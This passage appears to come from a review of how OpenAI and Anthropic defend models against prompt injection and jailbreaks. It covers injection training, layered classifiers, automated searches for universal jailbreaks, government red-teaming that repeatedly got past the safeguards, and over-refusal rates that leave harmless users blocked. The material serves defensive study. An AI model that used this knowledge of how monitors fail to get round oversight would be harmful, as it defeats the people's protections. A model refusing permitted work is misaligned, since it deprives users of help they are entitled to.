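GPT-Red trained mostly on prompt injections and less on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and attacks that use images. Jailbreak results for GPT-5.6 therefore give some idea of whether the training generalized to another kind of attack.

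GPT-5.6 Sol raised resistance to search and software injections to 91%, but the results suggest that this gain carried over very little to jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. On those, OpenAI found the model about as robust as earlier models and particularly similar to GPT-5.5. OpenAI was still changing the jailbreak test and calls its results directional, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

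Astra resisted jailbreaks better after OpenAI changed its robustness training. In one test, half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. In another, attackers could adapt over several turns, and OpenAI says they were quite different from those used in training. The improvement against these attackers is evidence that training on jailbreaks can make a model more robust to new attackers. But OpenAI built these attackers itself, so they may miss some of the same jailbreaks as the ones used in training.

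OpenAI also uses classifiers to catch harmful requests to its models and harmful answers from them. For GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the answer. On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases.

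To improve these defenses, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work unchanged on many different harmful requests. The best one hardly affected the model's abilities. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak let the model solve 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards until that figure was zero.

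The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI fixed the problems the institute reported. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and expects further testing to find similar ones. Its testers could read the blocking model's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts during testing, which real attackers can't, so an ordinary attacker would need longer. The earlier result of zero applied to only one jailbreak, and OpenAI learned little from fixing it about how many others remained.

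### Anthropic's classifiers and the cost of refusals

The AI developer Anthropic has relied on separate classifiers trained on generated text. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a written "constitution" defines which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable. A language model uses it to write training examples, which the researchers then alter to add variety. They also add large sets of harmless requests and answers to reduce false alarms. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's answer as it is generated.

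This differs from a loop that keeps only the target's errors, because the constitution determines what the generator writes about and developers can change it when they learn of a new threat. Coverage then depends on the developers' list of threats and on the variety of the examples.

Human testers spent thousands of hours attacking the first system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes its successor, which evaluates the whole exchange, and identifies a weakness in the earlier generation, which evaluated answers without the questions. An answer can look harmless until someone reads it alongside the question. More hard examples wouldn't have fixed this, because a classifier given only the answer can't use information in the question.

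That increased computation, so Anthropic added a first stage that uses little computation to screen all conversations and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. It also trained simple classifiers called linear probes and combined their outputs with those of the separate classifiers. The finished system uses one-fortieth of the computation of a classifier that reads every exchange in full.

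Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system. No attack got answers to all eight of the test's harmful questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This was a live test rather than a replay, but an attack that got full answers to seven questions and failed on the eighth would not have counted as a success. The result is evidence about universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't show how often someone could get an answer to one particular question.

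Comparing the two systems also can't show which change made the difference. The new system has more context, more stages and a different mix of classifiers, and the abstracts of the two papers describe different testing campaigns. The comparison with GPT-5.6 is also indirect because the UK institute's testers attacked a different system, on a different subject, and had more information about its defenses.

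Anthropic's new classifiers refuse 0.05% of requests in ordinary use, far below the rates for Redwood Research's injury filter and Markasserithodi and colleagues' chatbot. The low rate makes the system practical to run, but most everyday requests are nowhere near the boundary between harmful and harmless. If one request in 1,000 were a harmless question about dangerous chemistry or biology, the system could refuse half of those questions and still refuse only 0.05% of all requests.

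OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announcement reports that tests of general ability and over-refusal showed no harm from training with GPT-Red, but it gives no figures. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol cause some friction for harmless users. The safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as the previous ones did, and users whose requests are blocked can retry with a less capable model.

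The underlying model, by contrast, became less restrictive on biology. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of harmless biology requests in OpenAI's test, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, while its rate of safe responses to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.
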